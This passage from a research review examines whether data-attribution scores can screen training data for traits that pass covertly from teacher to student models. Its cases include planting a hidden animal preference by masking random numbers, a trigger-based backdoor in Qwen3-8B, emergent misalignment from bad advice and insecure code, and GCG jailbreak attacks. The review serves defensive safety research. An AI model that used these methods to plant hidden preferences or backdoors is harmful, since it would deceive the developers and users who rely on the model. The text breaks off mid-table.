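The gap also predicts transfer poorly when the data comes from a different model. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers write 40,000 sequences each, then used each untrained student's scores to select the top 10,000 from each teacher. The Qwen student named the owl 10.4% of the time after training on Qwen's numbers, 1.0% after Llama's and 2.1% after Gemma's. In five of the six pairings between different models, the selected owl data had a higher average score than the data from the student's own model, yet it always transferred less. A threshold set on one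 teacher's data could therefore raise false alarms on another's.

### Masking random numbers

The most direct application of attribution to this setting uses no teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) describe experiments with 19,990 prompts that ask the model to continue a list. A random number generator drew every number in the replies uniformly from 0 to 999, so the data contained no hidden preference. Long and Paulo then tried to create one by choosing which numbers to mask.

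Long and Paulo began by training a LoRA student for one epoch on all the numbers. For the query, they took the average gradient for answering "elephant" to 50 questions about a favourite animal and subtracted the average for 16 other animals. They scored each number by the dot product of this query with the number's gradient at the trained student. They then trained new students from the original model on the same data with some of the numbers masked.

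The original Llama-3.2-1B named the elephant in 17% of its answers. Masking the 27% of numbers that scored as most anti-elephant raised the rate to 80%, while masking the 27% that scored as most pro-elephant lowered it to almost zero. Masking numbers at random left it at 18% to 21%. The method also raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54%, for lions from 13% to 47% and for wolves from 4% to 45%. It had much less effect on animals the model rarely chose. Snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6% to 8%, and polar bears barely changed.

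The influence was spread across the whole ranking, which shows that a preference can come from many small contributions. Masking the most anti-elephant 1% of numbers gave an elephant rate of 22%, masking 10% gave 50%, and masking 50% gave the peak of 92%. Long and Paulo also masked one tenth of the ranking at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they masked the most pro-elephant tenth to 50% when they masked the most anti-elephant tenth, passing the level for random masking near the middle. They found no small set of numbers comparable to Schrodi and colleagues' divergence tokens. This does not contradict the earlier result, because divergence tokens are points where biased teachers disagree, and no teacher generated the random numbers.

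These scores came from a student that had already trained on the data, but no such student exists when the data is screened before distillation. Long and Paulo therefore repeated the test with scores from the original model, before it had trained on the data.

| Masked numbers and source of scores | 10% masked | 27% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-elephant, trained student | 50% | 80% | 83% |
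| Anti-elephant, untrained model | about 25–28% | about 25–28% | about 25–28% |
| Pro-elephant, trained student | 1% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Pro-elephant, untrained model | 12% | 3% | 1% |

The untrained model's scores were nearly useless for creating a preference but still worked for suppressing one. Compared with random masking, masking the 27% of numbers that were most pro-elephant cut the odds of naming the elephant about sevenfold, while masking the same share of anti-elephant numbers raised the odds less than twofold. A low starting rate therefore does not fully explain the asymmetry. Long and Paulo do not know why the method works.

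Planting a preference by masking seems to require a trained student's scores, but a defender can partly suppress one using scores available before training. This requires masking more data. With the untrained model's scores, masking 27% of the numbers reduced the preference rate to 3%, while with the trained student's scores, masking only 10% reduced it to 1%. Training a trial student first could therefore make the screen much more precise.

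The experiment does not show that such a screen would stop transfer from a real teacher. Masking pro-elephant numbers in uniform random data leaves a dataset that pushes the student away from elephants, so the rate fell well below the untrained model's 17%. Teacher-written data consistently pushes the student towards the trait, and the same masking might only weaken that push. Masking too much could also create an unintended aversion, since any filter that correlates with these scores changes what the student learns.

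Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers differ between models, and even between random seeds and data orders under the same training recipe. Auditors therefore can't share a list of dangerous numbers and would have to compute the scores again for each base model. The method also works best on models that encode multi-digit numbers as single tokens.

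## How well attribution scores match the results of retraining

The third premise of a screen is that attribution scores rank examples as retraining would. Long and Paulo's masking experiment supports this for one small model and one kind of data. Other researchers have tested attribution scores on training data whose content is related to the behaviour they study. They found that high-scoring examples matter more than random ones in small models trained from scratch, but the results conflict for fine-tuned models with billions of parameters.

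### Three ways to check a score

The most direct check is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without one example and comparing the change in behaviour with that example's score. In a large model, one example usually matters far less than the random seed and the order of the data. Suppose 10,000 number sequences together raise a student's rate of owl answers by 50 percentage points, with each contributing an equal 0.005 points. If the rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across otherwise identical runs, researchers would need 320,000 runs with a given sequence and 320,000 without it just to make the standard error as small as the effect. Fixing the seed and the data order reduces the noise, but the result then applies only to that particular run.

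The linear datamodeling score (LDS) relies on larger changes. Researchers draw many random subsets of the data, often 100 random halves, and train a model on each. They then predict each model's behaviour by adding up the scores of the examples it trained on:

predicted f(D) = Σ score(z), summed over every example z in the subset D

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual values, usually averaged over many queries. Even ideal attribution scores would have an LDS below 1, because randomness in retraining adds an error that no score can predict (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025, *Small-to-Large Generalization*).

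The LDS is not well suited to covert transfer. It tests the whole ranking, while a screen acts only on the top-ranked examples. Random halves of a teacher's number sequences would also contain about the same amount of signal. Feng and colleagues' lowest-rank students needed less than half of the data to acquire the full preference, so students trained on different halves might hardly differ, in which case the LDS would mostly measure noise.

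The check closest to a real screen is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and compare the resulting model with one retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. The random control matters because removing any data changes the model somewhat.

Many studies skip retraining and check whether the top-scoring examples have an expected property, such as sharing the query's topic. This takes little compute but is useless for data with no visible connection to the trait.

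### Early doubts about large language models

Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi argued in 2021 that influence functions are fragile in deep networks. In 2022, Bae and colleagues found that most of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining results arises because the formula estimates a different quantity from the one retraining measures. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested influence functions on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA, and concluded that they mostly do not work on such models (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024).

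One study compared representation similarity, which measures how alike a model's internal activity is on two texts, with three gradient-based methods: the gradient dot product, LiSSA and DataInf, an approximation for LoRA models that needs less compute. In one test, training on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones made Llama comply with about 90% of harmful requests. Each method then ranked the training examples by how responsible they were for a harmful answer. The gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time in Llama, while a random choice would succeed 8% of the time. Results well below chance suggest that a few harmless examples dominated the rankings for almost every query. Representation similarity ranked a harmful example first 97.7% of the time, but its top 20 contained only 51% of the harmful examples in Llama and 16% in Mistral.

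The first of Li and colleagues' three explanations is that the curvature correction has almost no effect. A LoRA model has many weights but few directions with much curvature, so applying the damped inverse is close to multiplying every gradient by 1/λ. LiSSA's results closely matched those of the plain dot product, as this explanation predicts. But the examples' gradients lie in the directions with curvature, so the correction can still reorder the examples even if it is nearly uniform in all other directions.

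A second proposed explanation is that gradients are unreliable near the end of training. Gradient-based scores had poor and unstable accuracy as fine-tuning progressed, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

The third objection is that changes in a model's weights do not correspond to changes in its behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama's weights equally far, yet the model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after the harmless fine-tuning and 91% after the harmful fine-tuning. The objection is weak because influence functions use the direction of the movement as well as its length.

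The study did not include EK-FAC, and it evaluated most of the scores against labels. In its one retraining experiment, models trained on examples chosen by representation similarity outperformed models trained on gradient-chosen examples on two of three tasks. Later work confirmed that gradient-based scores can fail badly in fine-tuned models, but overturned the general conclusion that they do not work.

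### Removing high-scoring sentences from small models

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentences taught the models 15 points of English grammar. Each query used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical, such as one with "themselves" where the other has "herself". It measured how strongly the model preferred the grammatical sentence, with more weight on pairs that were difficult for the model.

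Dai and colleagues scored every training sentence with EK-FAC. They set aside sentences that directly contained the construction and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, with the remaining data in the same order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. With these and other controls, the study required 270 models and about 5,700 GPU-hours.

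Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 points of grammar and all five sets of initial weights. The extra loss of accuracy on new sentence pairs ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that scored highly for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but on the others by only 0.3.

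This is good evidence that EK-FAC can find groups of examples that matter, even when none of them obviously contains the behaviour. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the scores predict the size of the effect. The losses were also largest for grammar the models had barely learned, with a correlation of −0.78 between a model's original accuracy and its extra loss. A trait that a student has learned well may therefore be harder to remove than the median suggests.

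Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models to establish which data mattered before they tested the attribution scores. They trained GPT-2 models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a particular construction. In the larger runs, removing those sentences reduced accuracy to chance or below for three of four constructions. They then used the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens to check how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each query came from the removed set.

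K-FAC was the best method on all four constructions, reaching 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", 51% for two others and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Facts were harder, with at most 35% of the top ten containing both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. This is partly because facts do not depend on a clear set of sentences. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, from 18.8%. An attribution method cannot find a small set of responsible examples if the model learned from evidence scattered across the corpus.

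### Conflicting results from fine-tuned models

Students in subliminal learning experiments are fine-tuned models, so tests of fine-tuning are more relevant. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples. They used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 examples that most encouraged the model to decline unanswerable questions and the 1,600 that most discouraged it. They then retrained after either deleting one group or doubling its weight.

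Neither change reliably had more effect than the same change to random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction. Using 800 or 3,200 examples gave no consistent improvement. The scores did no better in a test of safety refusals in the 7-billion-parameter model. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the model's safety score was 0.841 with all the data. Deleting the examples identified as supporting refusal lowered it to 0.825, while deleting random ones lowered it to 0.806. Replacing the responses in high-scoring examples did change the model's behaviour far more than replacing random ones, so the scores carried some information, but they would have been of little use to a screen that deletes examples.

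Luo and colleagues' results may conflict with Dai and colleagues' because the models differed in what they knew beforehand. Dai and colleagues' models had to learn grammar from the corpus, whereas Luo and colleagues' models may already have had some ability to decline questions. Subliminal learning falls between the two cases because the student starts as a capable model but acquires the trait from the new data.

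*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest positive result for a large model. Three of the researchers had worked on the sceptical 2024 paper. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions and planted a backdoor with examples that gave a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. Other examples contained the same trigger in different contexts and had correct answers. The table gives each method's AUROC for finding the poisoned examples with two different queries. TRAK compresses gradients and corrects them with an approximate inverse matrix.

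| Method | Query: loss on the whole response | Query: logit of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| TRAK | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| LESS | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| TracIn | 0.88 | **0.97** |

Removing the 10% of examples with the highest TracIn scores, computed with the answer's logit as the query, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5% after retraining. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. About 84% of the removed examples were poisoned.

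The result gives only limited support for screening data before distillation. TracIn uses checkpoints from the training run, which do not exist until the student trains. An auditor could compute gradient similarity on the base model, but here it was close to chance even when computed after training. Representation similarity, which performed best in 2024, had an AUROC of 0.78, but it flagged 21% of the harmless examples that contained the trigger, twice the rate of random selection. It seems to have responded partly to the trigger. In a teacher's number lists, harmful examples may resemble harmless ones as closely as they resemble each other, which would make them hard to separate by this method.

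### Scores that answer different questions

Li and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution methods often give different results because they estimate different quantities. A score depends on three choices: the behaviour to measure, the change to the example (such as removing it or giving it more weight), and how the model responds to that change (such as by taking a single training step or training to a new optimum).

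To separate these choices from approximation errors, the researchers used logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where they could calculate the effects accurately. Even there, the ranking for a single training step barely correlated with the ranking for re-optimizing the model after a very small change in an example's weight. Removing an example and giving it more weight also produced different rankings. With all three choices fixed, a linear approximation ranked examples well for small changes and less well for larger ones.

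The best query also depended on the method. For an image classifier trained with 20% wrong labels, removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked as most harmful raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the query was the logit of the correct class, but by only 1.1 points when it was the loss. LiSSA, however, gave a better overall ranking with the loss than with the logit.

A screen that uses gradient dot products at the base model may therefore rank the effects of one training step correctly but rank the effects of full training badly. The evidence from number sequences matches this. Liu and colleagues' gradient scores closely predicted the effect of one step, even though the data had no topic in common with the trait. But when Long and Paulo used the untrained model's scores to create a preference through full training, the scores worked poorly.

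### Word overlap and gradient size

Gradient-based scores are often higher for examples that share words with the query, especially in smaller models. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues asked which of 400 training sequences most influenced an answer about an AI assistant's goals. Their Bayesian method gave its highest scores to sequences that shared common tokens with the answer, such as full stops and the word "to". Neither their method nor EK-FAC gave its highest scores to sequences with an obvious connection to the question.

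Word overlap can be a real cause of learning, so attribution scores that reflect it aren't always wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues compared their scores with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the distinctive words they share with a query. BM25 scored perfectly at finding sentences with reflexive pronouns, while the best attribution method reached only 30%. But BM25 did worse than the best attribution method on two of the other constructions and on facts.

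Word overlap also doesn't explain Dai and colleagues' results. By the BM25 measure, their influential sentences were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the query as random sentences were. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores did less damage than removing the 60,000 with the highest influence. The influential sentences resembled the query mostly in structure. They at least partly met the grammatical conditions for the construction at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

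If the data consists of numbers and the query is about owls, there are no animal words to distort the score, but other shared features could still affect it, such as commas, short answers or the markers that open a reply. These features would make up a larger part of the score if the connection with the trait is weak, so the problem is probably worse for covert transfer. Subtracting a comparison answer's score should help. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, this kind of subtraction was essential for two of the four constructions and made little difference for the others.

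Gradient size causes errors unrelated to topic. Dot products favour examples with large gradients, but correcting for size can create the opposite bias. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, and 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as a place name and a date. They think the scaling gave too much weight to a single name in a very short text. For Qwen3-8B's backdoor, ranking examples by gradient size alone gave an AUROC of 0.57, so size contained little useful information.

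These biases are no more likely in lists of numbers than in ordinary text, but they are harder to notice because nobody can tell by reading a number sequence whether its high score is justified. In ordinary text, a researcher can see that a date and a place name do not explain a fact.

### Rankings that change between runs

Kreer and colleagues measured the LDS of four methods on a small image classifier and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. EK-FAC, gradient similarity and their Bayesian method gave similar results within each seed, but the LDS varied substantially between seeds. They concluded that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions do not fully capture the effect of individual examples.

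The language-model test used Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. It involved fine-tuning the model 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, and predicting its loss on other passages.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

A rank correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. The curvature correction improved on plain gradient similarity by only 0.023, which is small compared with the spread. The Bayesian method had matched EK-FAC on images, but it did worst here even after a wide search for good settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights. They also found that running EK-FAC twice with the same settings sometimes gave different results, probably because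 the software estimates curvature from randomly sampled outputs.

Low scores for single models are consistent with Dai and colleagues' success. A ranking that correlates only weakly with the results of retraining can still pick out 60,000 sentences that matter more on average, because individual errors partly cancel. It is much less useful for deciding whether one output is safe.

This instability is probably worse for covert transfer. Sentences about grammar contain structure that any model of English must learn, so different runs may well rely on the same ones. But the most effective numbers in Long and Paulo's experiment changed from run to run, so an auditor's ranking could be correct for one student and wrong for the next, even if both use the same data and settings.

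### Scores that do not add up for groups

Attribution scores estimate the effect of one example at a time, but a screen removes many together. Adding up the individual scores correctly estimates their combined effect only if each example has the same effect whether or not the others are present.

For example, suppose a student's rate of owl answers after training on n sequences is 60% × (1 − e^(−n/2,000)). The rate rises quickly at first and then levels off, reaching 59.6% with 10,000 sequences. Removing one sequence then lowers it by only 0.0002 percentage points. The table compares the drop predicted by adding up these single-sequence effects with the actual drop.

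| Sequences removed | Predicted drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.0 point | 4.5 points |
| 9,000 | 1.8 points | 36.0 points |

All the sequences in this example are equally useful, so the ranking is not affected. The problem is more serious when some examples have many substitutes and others have none. A leave-one-out score then ranks a weak but unique example above a member of a large group whose members together produce most of the trait. TracIn partly avoids this problem, as it does with duplicates.

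Even in their successful grammar study, Dai and colleagues note that influence functions may miss redundant sentences whose effect appears only when the whole group is removed.

A teacher's number lists are likely to be an especially difficult case, because the teacher wrote them all in response to similar prompts and no list contains a unique fact or construction. Poisoned examples with a specific trigger are also somewhat redundant, but they form a distinct group, so filtering by a good score can remove almost all of them.

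### From small models to large ones

If rankings carry over between models of different sizes, an auditor could score the data with a small model and apply the result to a large student. Khaddaj and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea by training language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. The datasets that helped small models usually helped the largest one too, even when the small model had 57 million parameters and took 175 times less compute to train than the largest. On some tasks this held even when the small model answered no better than chance. The agreement was weaker on two sets of questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially with the smallest model.

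Those comparisons involved whole datasets. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the LDS of individual example scores only on image classifiers. Scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the behavior of the largest ImageNet classifier almost as well as its own scores did (an LDS of 0.19 versus 0.21). For language models, they used small models' scores to choose pretraining data for a 760-million-parameter model. Training on the chosen data worked better than training on random data, and the benefit began to shrink only when the small model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

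Luo and colleagues compared rankings directly in larger models. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2 shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-scoring examples and 49.5% of their lowest-scoring ones, against 2.5% expected by chance. Rankings agreed less reliably across model families. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of the examples that Gemma3-4B ranked lowest were among the highest-ranked for the other three models, so the same example could have opposite predicted effects. Examples chosen with the 1-billion-parameter model still had larger effects than random ones in the other models, but the researchers tested this by rewriting responses, not by deleting examples.

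These examples were visibly connected to unanswerable questions, and models of different sizes can all learn from such connections. Covert signals in number lists depend much more on the particular base model. A smaller model from the same family has different weights, so its ranking may be of little use for the larger student.

Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is the largest model that researchers in these studies retrained after removing high-scoring examples. Li and colleagues (2026) repeated their detection tests on Gemma-2-9B and saw the same overall trend. Grosse and colleagues calculated influence for models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they validated EK-FAC by comparing it with approximations that take more compute, and approximations can agree with each other without matching the results of retraining.

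## Tests on training data with visible faults

Emergent misalignment is the closest case to covert transfer where researchers have tested attribution on an unwanted disposition. Narrow faults in the training data lead to broad misbehaviour, so an attribution method has to connect texts on different subjects, as it would to trace a preference for owls back to lists of numbers.

Attribution methods that succeed on data with visible faults may not predict covert transfer. Bad career advice and a malicious answer about ruling the world are both recognizably harmful, so their gradients may overlap because of what the texts mean. Number lists and a fondness for owls share no such meaning, and any overlap between their gradients depends heavily on the base model. A content classifier is also a strong alternative when faults are visible, so a gradient score is worth computing on such data only if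 it finds something the classifier misses.

### Some bad advice does more damage

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on three datasets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 examples. They scored every example with EK-FAC and with gradient cosine, using the query built from graded answers to 44 questions. They then removed the examples at the top or bottom of each ranking and retrained 12 times per filter, with four random initializations and three data orders.

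For comparison, they used WildGuard, an open classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice as harmful, so they ranked the examples by the probability it assigned to that label. The table shows the results of removing 20% of the career advice.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45%, the same as with all the data |
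| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Some examples clearly matter more than others, but removing the most influential ones gives a defender only a modest benefit. A model trained without the most influential fifth still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Removing the least influential examples increased misalignment by about twice as much as removing the most influential ones reduced it. The least influential examples may dilute the worse ones, since Paulo and colleagues also found that training on a small part of the data could produce slightly more misalignment than training on all of it.

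When the researchers split the data into ten equal groups by score and trained on one at a time, misalignment generally rose with the group's score. Training on the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. Ranking the data with WildGuard usually produced a smaller spread. These results are good evidence for the third premise in a fine-tuned model with billions of parameters, a setting in which Luo and colleagues' deletions had no reliable effect.

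EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient cosine, which needs no curvature estimate. Paulo and colleagues therefore used gradient cosine for ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. In all ten models, removing the most influential 20% of training examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential 20%. Ranking examples by length or training loss predicted little or nothing.

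The most influential examples tended to be absurd. One told an aspiring digital marketer to avoid all courses, post at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years' experience. Influence correlated moderately with how wrong and how overconfident a language model rated the advice. Selecting data by those ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence, so the influence scores contain information beyond these visible features.

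### Replacing sample answers with an internal direction

A query built from sampled answers can pick up incidental details of their wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead used a direction in the model's internal activity. Let a(x, θ) be the activity at one layer when the model with weights θ processes a text x, and let v be a persona vector, a direction associated with a trait such as malice. The query is

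f(θ) = v·a(x, θ)

The gradient of f replaces the gradient of an answer's log-probability in the influence function, and the rest of the formula stays the same. The texts x are still answers from the fine-tuned model, chosen because they show the trait strongly.

In one example, the model recommended a weapon for revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Standard influence functions gave high scores to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence instead gave high scores to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, most of it from the malicious part of the dataset.

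Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets, each half harmless and half faulty. The faults were extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. On all four, filtering the data with Concept Influence and retraining controlled malice in Qwen2.5-7B better than filtering with standard influence functions. Concept Influence also controlled sycophancy better than standard influence functions, but a simpler method did best on two of the datasets.

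That simpler method comes from dropping parts of the formula. Ignoring curvature, and assuming that changes to the weights affect all directions of internal activity equally, reduces the score to −v·∇ₐL. This measures whether lowering the loss on an example would push the activity along v. Projection difference estimates the same quantity without gradients:

v·[a(prompt, response in the data) − a(prompt, model's own response)]

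The vector filter goes further and drops the second term, which avoids generating a response to every prompt. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding curvature estimation for the two gradient-based methods.

| Method | Time | Speed relative to standard influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard influence function | 1,161 seconds | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | about the same |
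| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 times as fast |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 times as fast |

Concept Influence therefore improves accuracy but doesn't save time. The two approximations save a lot of time and need only the base model, so an auditor could use them before distillation. However, they worked well mainly when the faulty data resembled the trait. With the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples.

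Number lists resemble the trait even less than wrong arithmetic resembles malice. The vector filter would probably fail on them because it measures only internal activity, and Hadley and Gultepe could not detect a steered teacher's vector in that activity before training.

The vector filter was the best method on ordinary data with some visible toxicity. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and a malice score of 0.8. A method that works well on data like this can still be useless for predicting covert transfer.

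After their sceptical 2024 study of influence functions, Li, Zhao and colleagues also used internal activity in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025). They trace harmful outputs to training data through gradients with respect to a model's internal representations, because they consider gradients with respect to its weights too noisy and computationally demanding.

### Masking the words that carry misalignment

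The experiments with number lists found a signal concentrated at certain positions within each list. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for similar concentration in 6,849 examples of bad medical advice. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a published LoRA adapter, the set of trained weight changes that makes the model misaligned. A token's score is the amount by which the adapter raises its log-probability:

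s(token) = log P(token | base model with adapter) − log P(token | base model)

For a small weight change Δ, this is approximately the dot product of Δ with the gradient of the token's log-probability. It is close to a token-level version of Madl's coverage, but it uses a trained student's displacement instead of the teacher's and doesn't divide by length. Computing it only requires running the model with and without the adapter.

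The highest-scoring 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total positive score, and the top 10% for about half. Masud and Parvez masked the top 40% when fine-tuning new, smaller students. The table shows how often each student gave misaligned but coherent answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

| Student | No masking | Random 40% masked | Top 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.0% | 0.4% |
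| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.5% | 6.4% | 0.1% |

This is a far larger reduction than Paulo and colleagues achieved by removing whole examples. The misalignment could well be spread across nearly all the examples but concentrated in a minority of the tokens in each, much like the divergence tokens in number lists. The two reductions are only loosely comparable, though, because masking 40% of the tokens is a much stronger intervention and removed well over half of the positive score.

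The random mask is also a weak control. High-scoring tokens often have high loss under the base model (correlation 0.68), so masking them removes much more of the training loss than masking the same number at random. Masud and Parvez did not compare their mask with one that covers tokens with equally high loss, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from attribution and how much from removing high-loss tokens. They also trained only one student per condition.

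The masked Llama student did learn less of the bad advice. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 12.5 on held-out examples, compared with 6.3 for the student trained without masking. Perplexity rose most for confident and reassuring words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", where it was 3.7 times as high as with random masking, compared with 1.3 times for medical vocabulary. Masud and Parvez suggest that unwarranted certainty may contribute more to misalignment than the medical content does. The evidence for this is weaker in Qwen, where confident words score highly mostly because they are rare.

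The method needs an adapter already trained on the bad data. In distillation, a teacher fine-tuned from the student's base model could replace the adapter, because the teacher's weights exist before the student trains. The score would then be the difference between the log-probabilities that the teacher and the base model give each token. This score is similar to Liu and colleagues' preference gap, which worked much better in Qwen than in Llama.

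### Scores from the base model and from other models

Paulo and colleagues, like Masud and Parvez, computed their scores with a model that had already learned the misbehaviour, but a screen has to work before the model learns it. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026) made the comparison directly, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code.

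They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from models that had become misaligned after training on the insecure code. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers. To save computation, they used only the last four blocks of the network, compressed the gradients and left out the curvature correction. The table shows the AUROC for separating insecure code from secure code.

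| Model used to compute gradients | After training on insecure code | Before training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.604 | 0.552 |

Before training, the Mistral scores were below chance and the Qwen scores only slightly above it. Smaller Qwen models scored at most 0.590. A real auditor would be at a further disadvantage, because the harmful answers in the query came from models already trained on the data.

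This is the most direct evidence against the first premise from outside covert transfer itself. Its one limitation is that Reddy and colleagues checked these scores against the labels "secure" and "insecure" without retraining. Some insecure examples may contribute little to misalignment, so a useful score need not separate the two groups perfectly. But it should rank the secure examples lower on average, because they do not produce emergent misalignment.

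Scores from one model are also less useful for another. Paulo and colleagues compared how different models ranked the same advice. On the car advice, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6, but on the other two datasets some were negative. When they filtered OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, the effect on misalignment was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Using scores from a model in the same family did not reliably help. Scores from Qwen2.5-14B, for example, transferred best to the 7-billion-parameter version, but even there they had only half the effect of the smaller model's own scores.

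Reddy and colleagues found that transfer could work in one direction and fail in the other. The misaligned Mistral model still separated insecure from secure code well when the query used Qwen's harmful answers (0.832). When the query used Mistral's answers, the misaligned Qwen model scored 0.247, so filtering by its scores would have removed mostly secure code.

Rankings from different random seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, but the numbers that were most effective in Long and Paulo's work changed between seeds. Visible faults probably make rankings more stable, because every run can learn from the same meaning.

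### When gradients find more than a content classifier

A classifier can tell bad data from good almost perfectly. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, and WildGuard identified the bad half with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing the top 20% of examples by EK-FAC score left slightly less misalignment than removing the top 20% by WildGuard score, so EK-FAC was a little better at finding the bad advice that contributed most to misalignment. A developer who could remove all the bad advice would still do better with the classifier.

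Gradients can also help find faults that a classifier has no category for. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, hid either 97 or 65 unsafe exchanges among about 41,600 ordinary conversations. They also added unsafe requests with safe replies, which a filter should keep. They scored each example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient of a small set of known unsafe examples.

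Using a model's harmful answers as the query worked poorly when the answers were long, because most of the words in them are harmless and obscure the signal from the rest. Pan and colleagues therefore used a classifier to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, had people check them, and used the confirmed ones as the query for the gradient score. The method improved detection of unsafe exchanges by up to 7.5% over the best alternatives, and detection of gender bias by up to 44.1%. Both figures are for the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare targets. Models retrained on the filtered data were also safer.

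The final version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, distinguishes critical tokens, which make a text unsafe, from neutral ones such as common words and harmless facts. It then reduces the influence of the neutral tokens on the representations (gradients or internal activity) of both the training examples and the known unsafe examples. This significantly improved attribution methods, which then outperformed the leading classifiers on both unsafe exchanges and gender bias.

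Removing a few examples can be enough when the harmful ones are rare and distinct. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports one setting in which retraining without the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS improved safety more than using WildGuard to choose which examples to remove. In covert transfer, the harmful examples are not rare and distinct, because a teacher with the trait writes every output. The critical tokens are also not recognizably unsafe, so a denoising method would need another way to find them, such as comparing teachers with different biases.

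Gradients had their largest advantage on data with few visible faults. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, by gradient similarity to a collection of unsafe responses. They removed the top-scoring 20% and called the remainder SafeTulu. The gradients came from Qwen3-0.6B, which had not been fine-tuned on Tulu 3, so the screening took place before any training on the dataset.

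They then trained larger models and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
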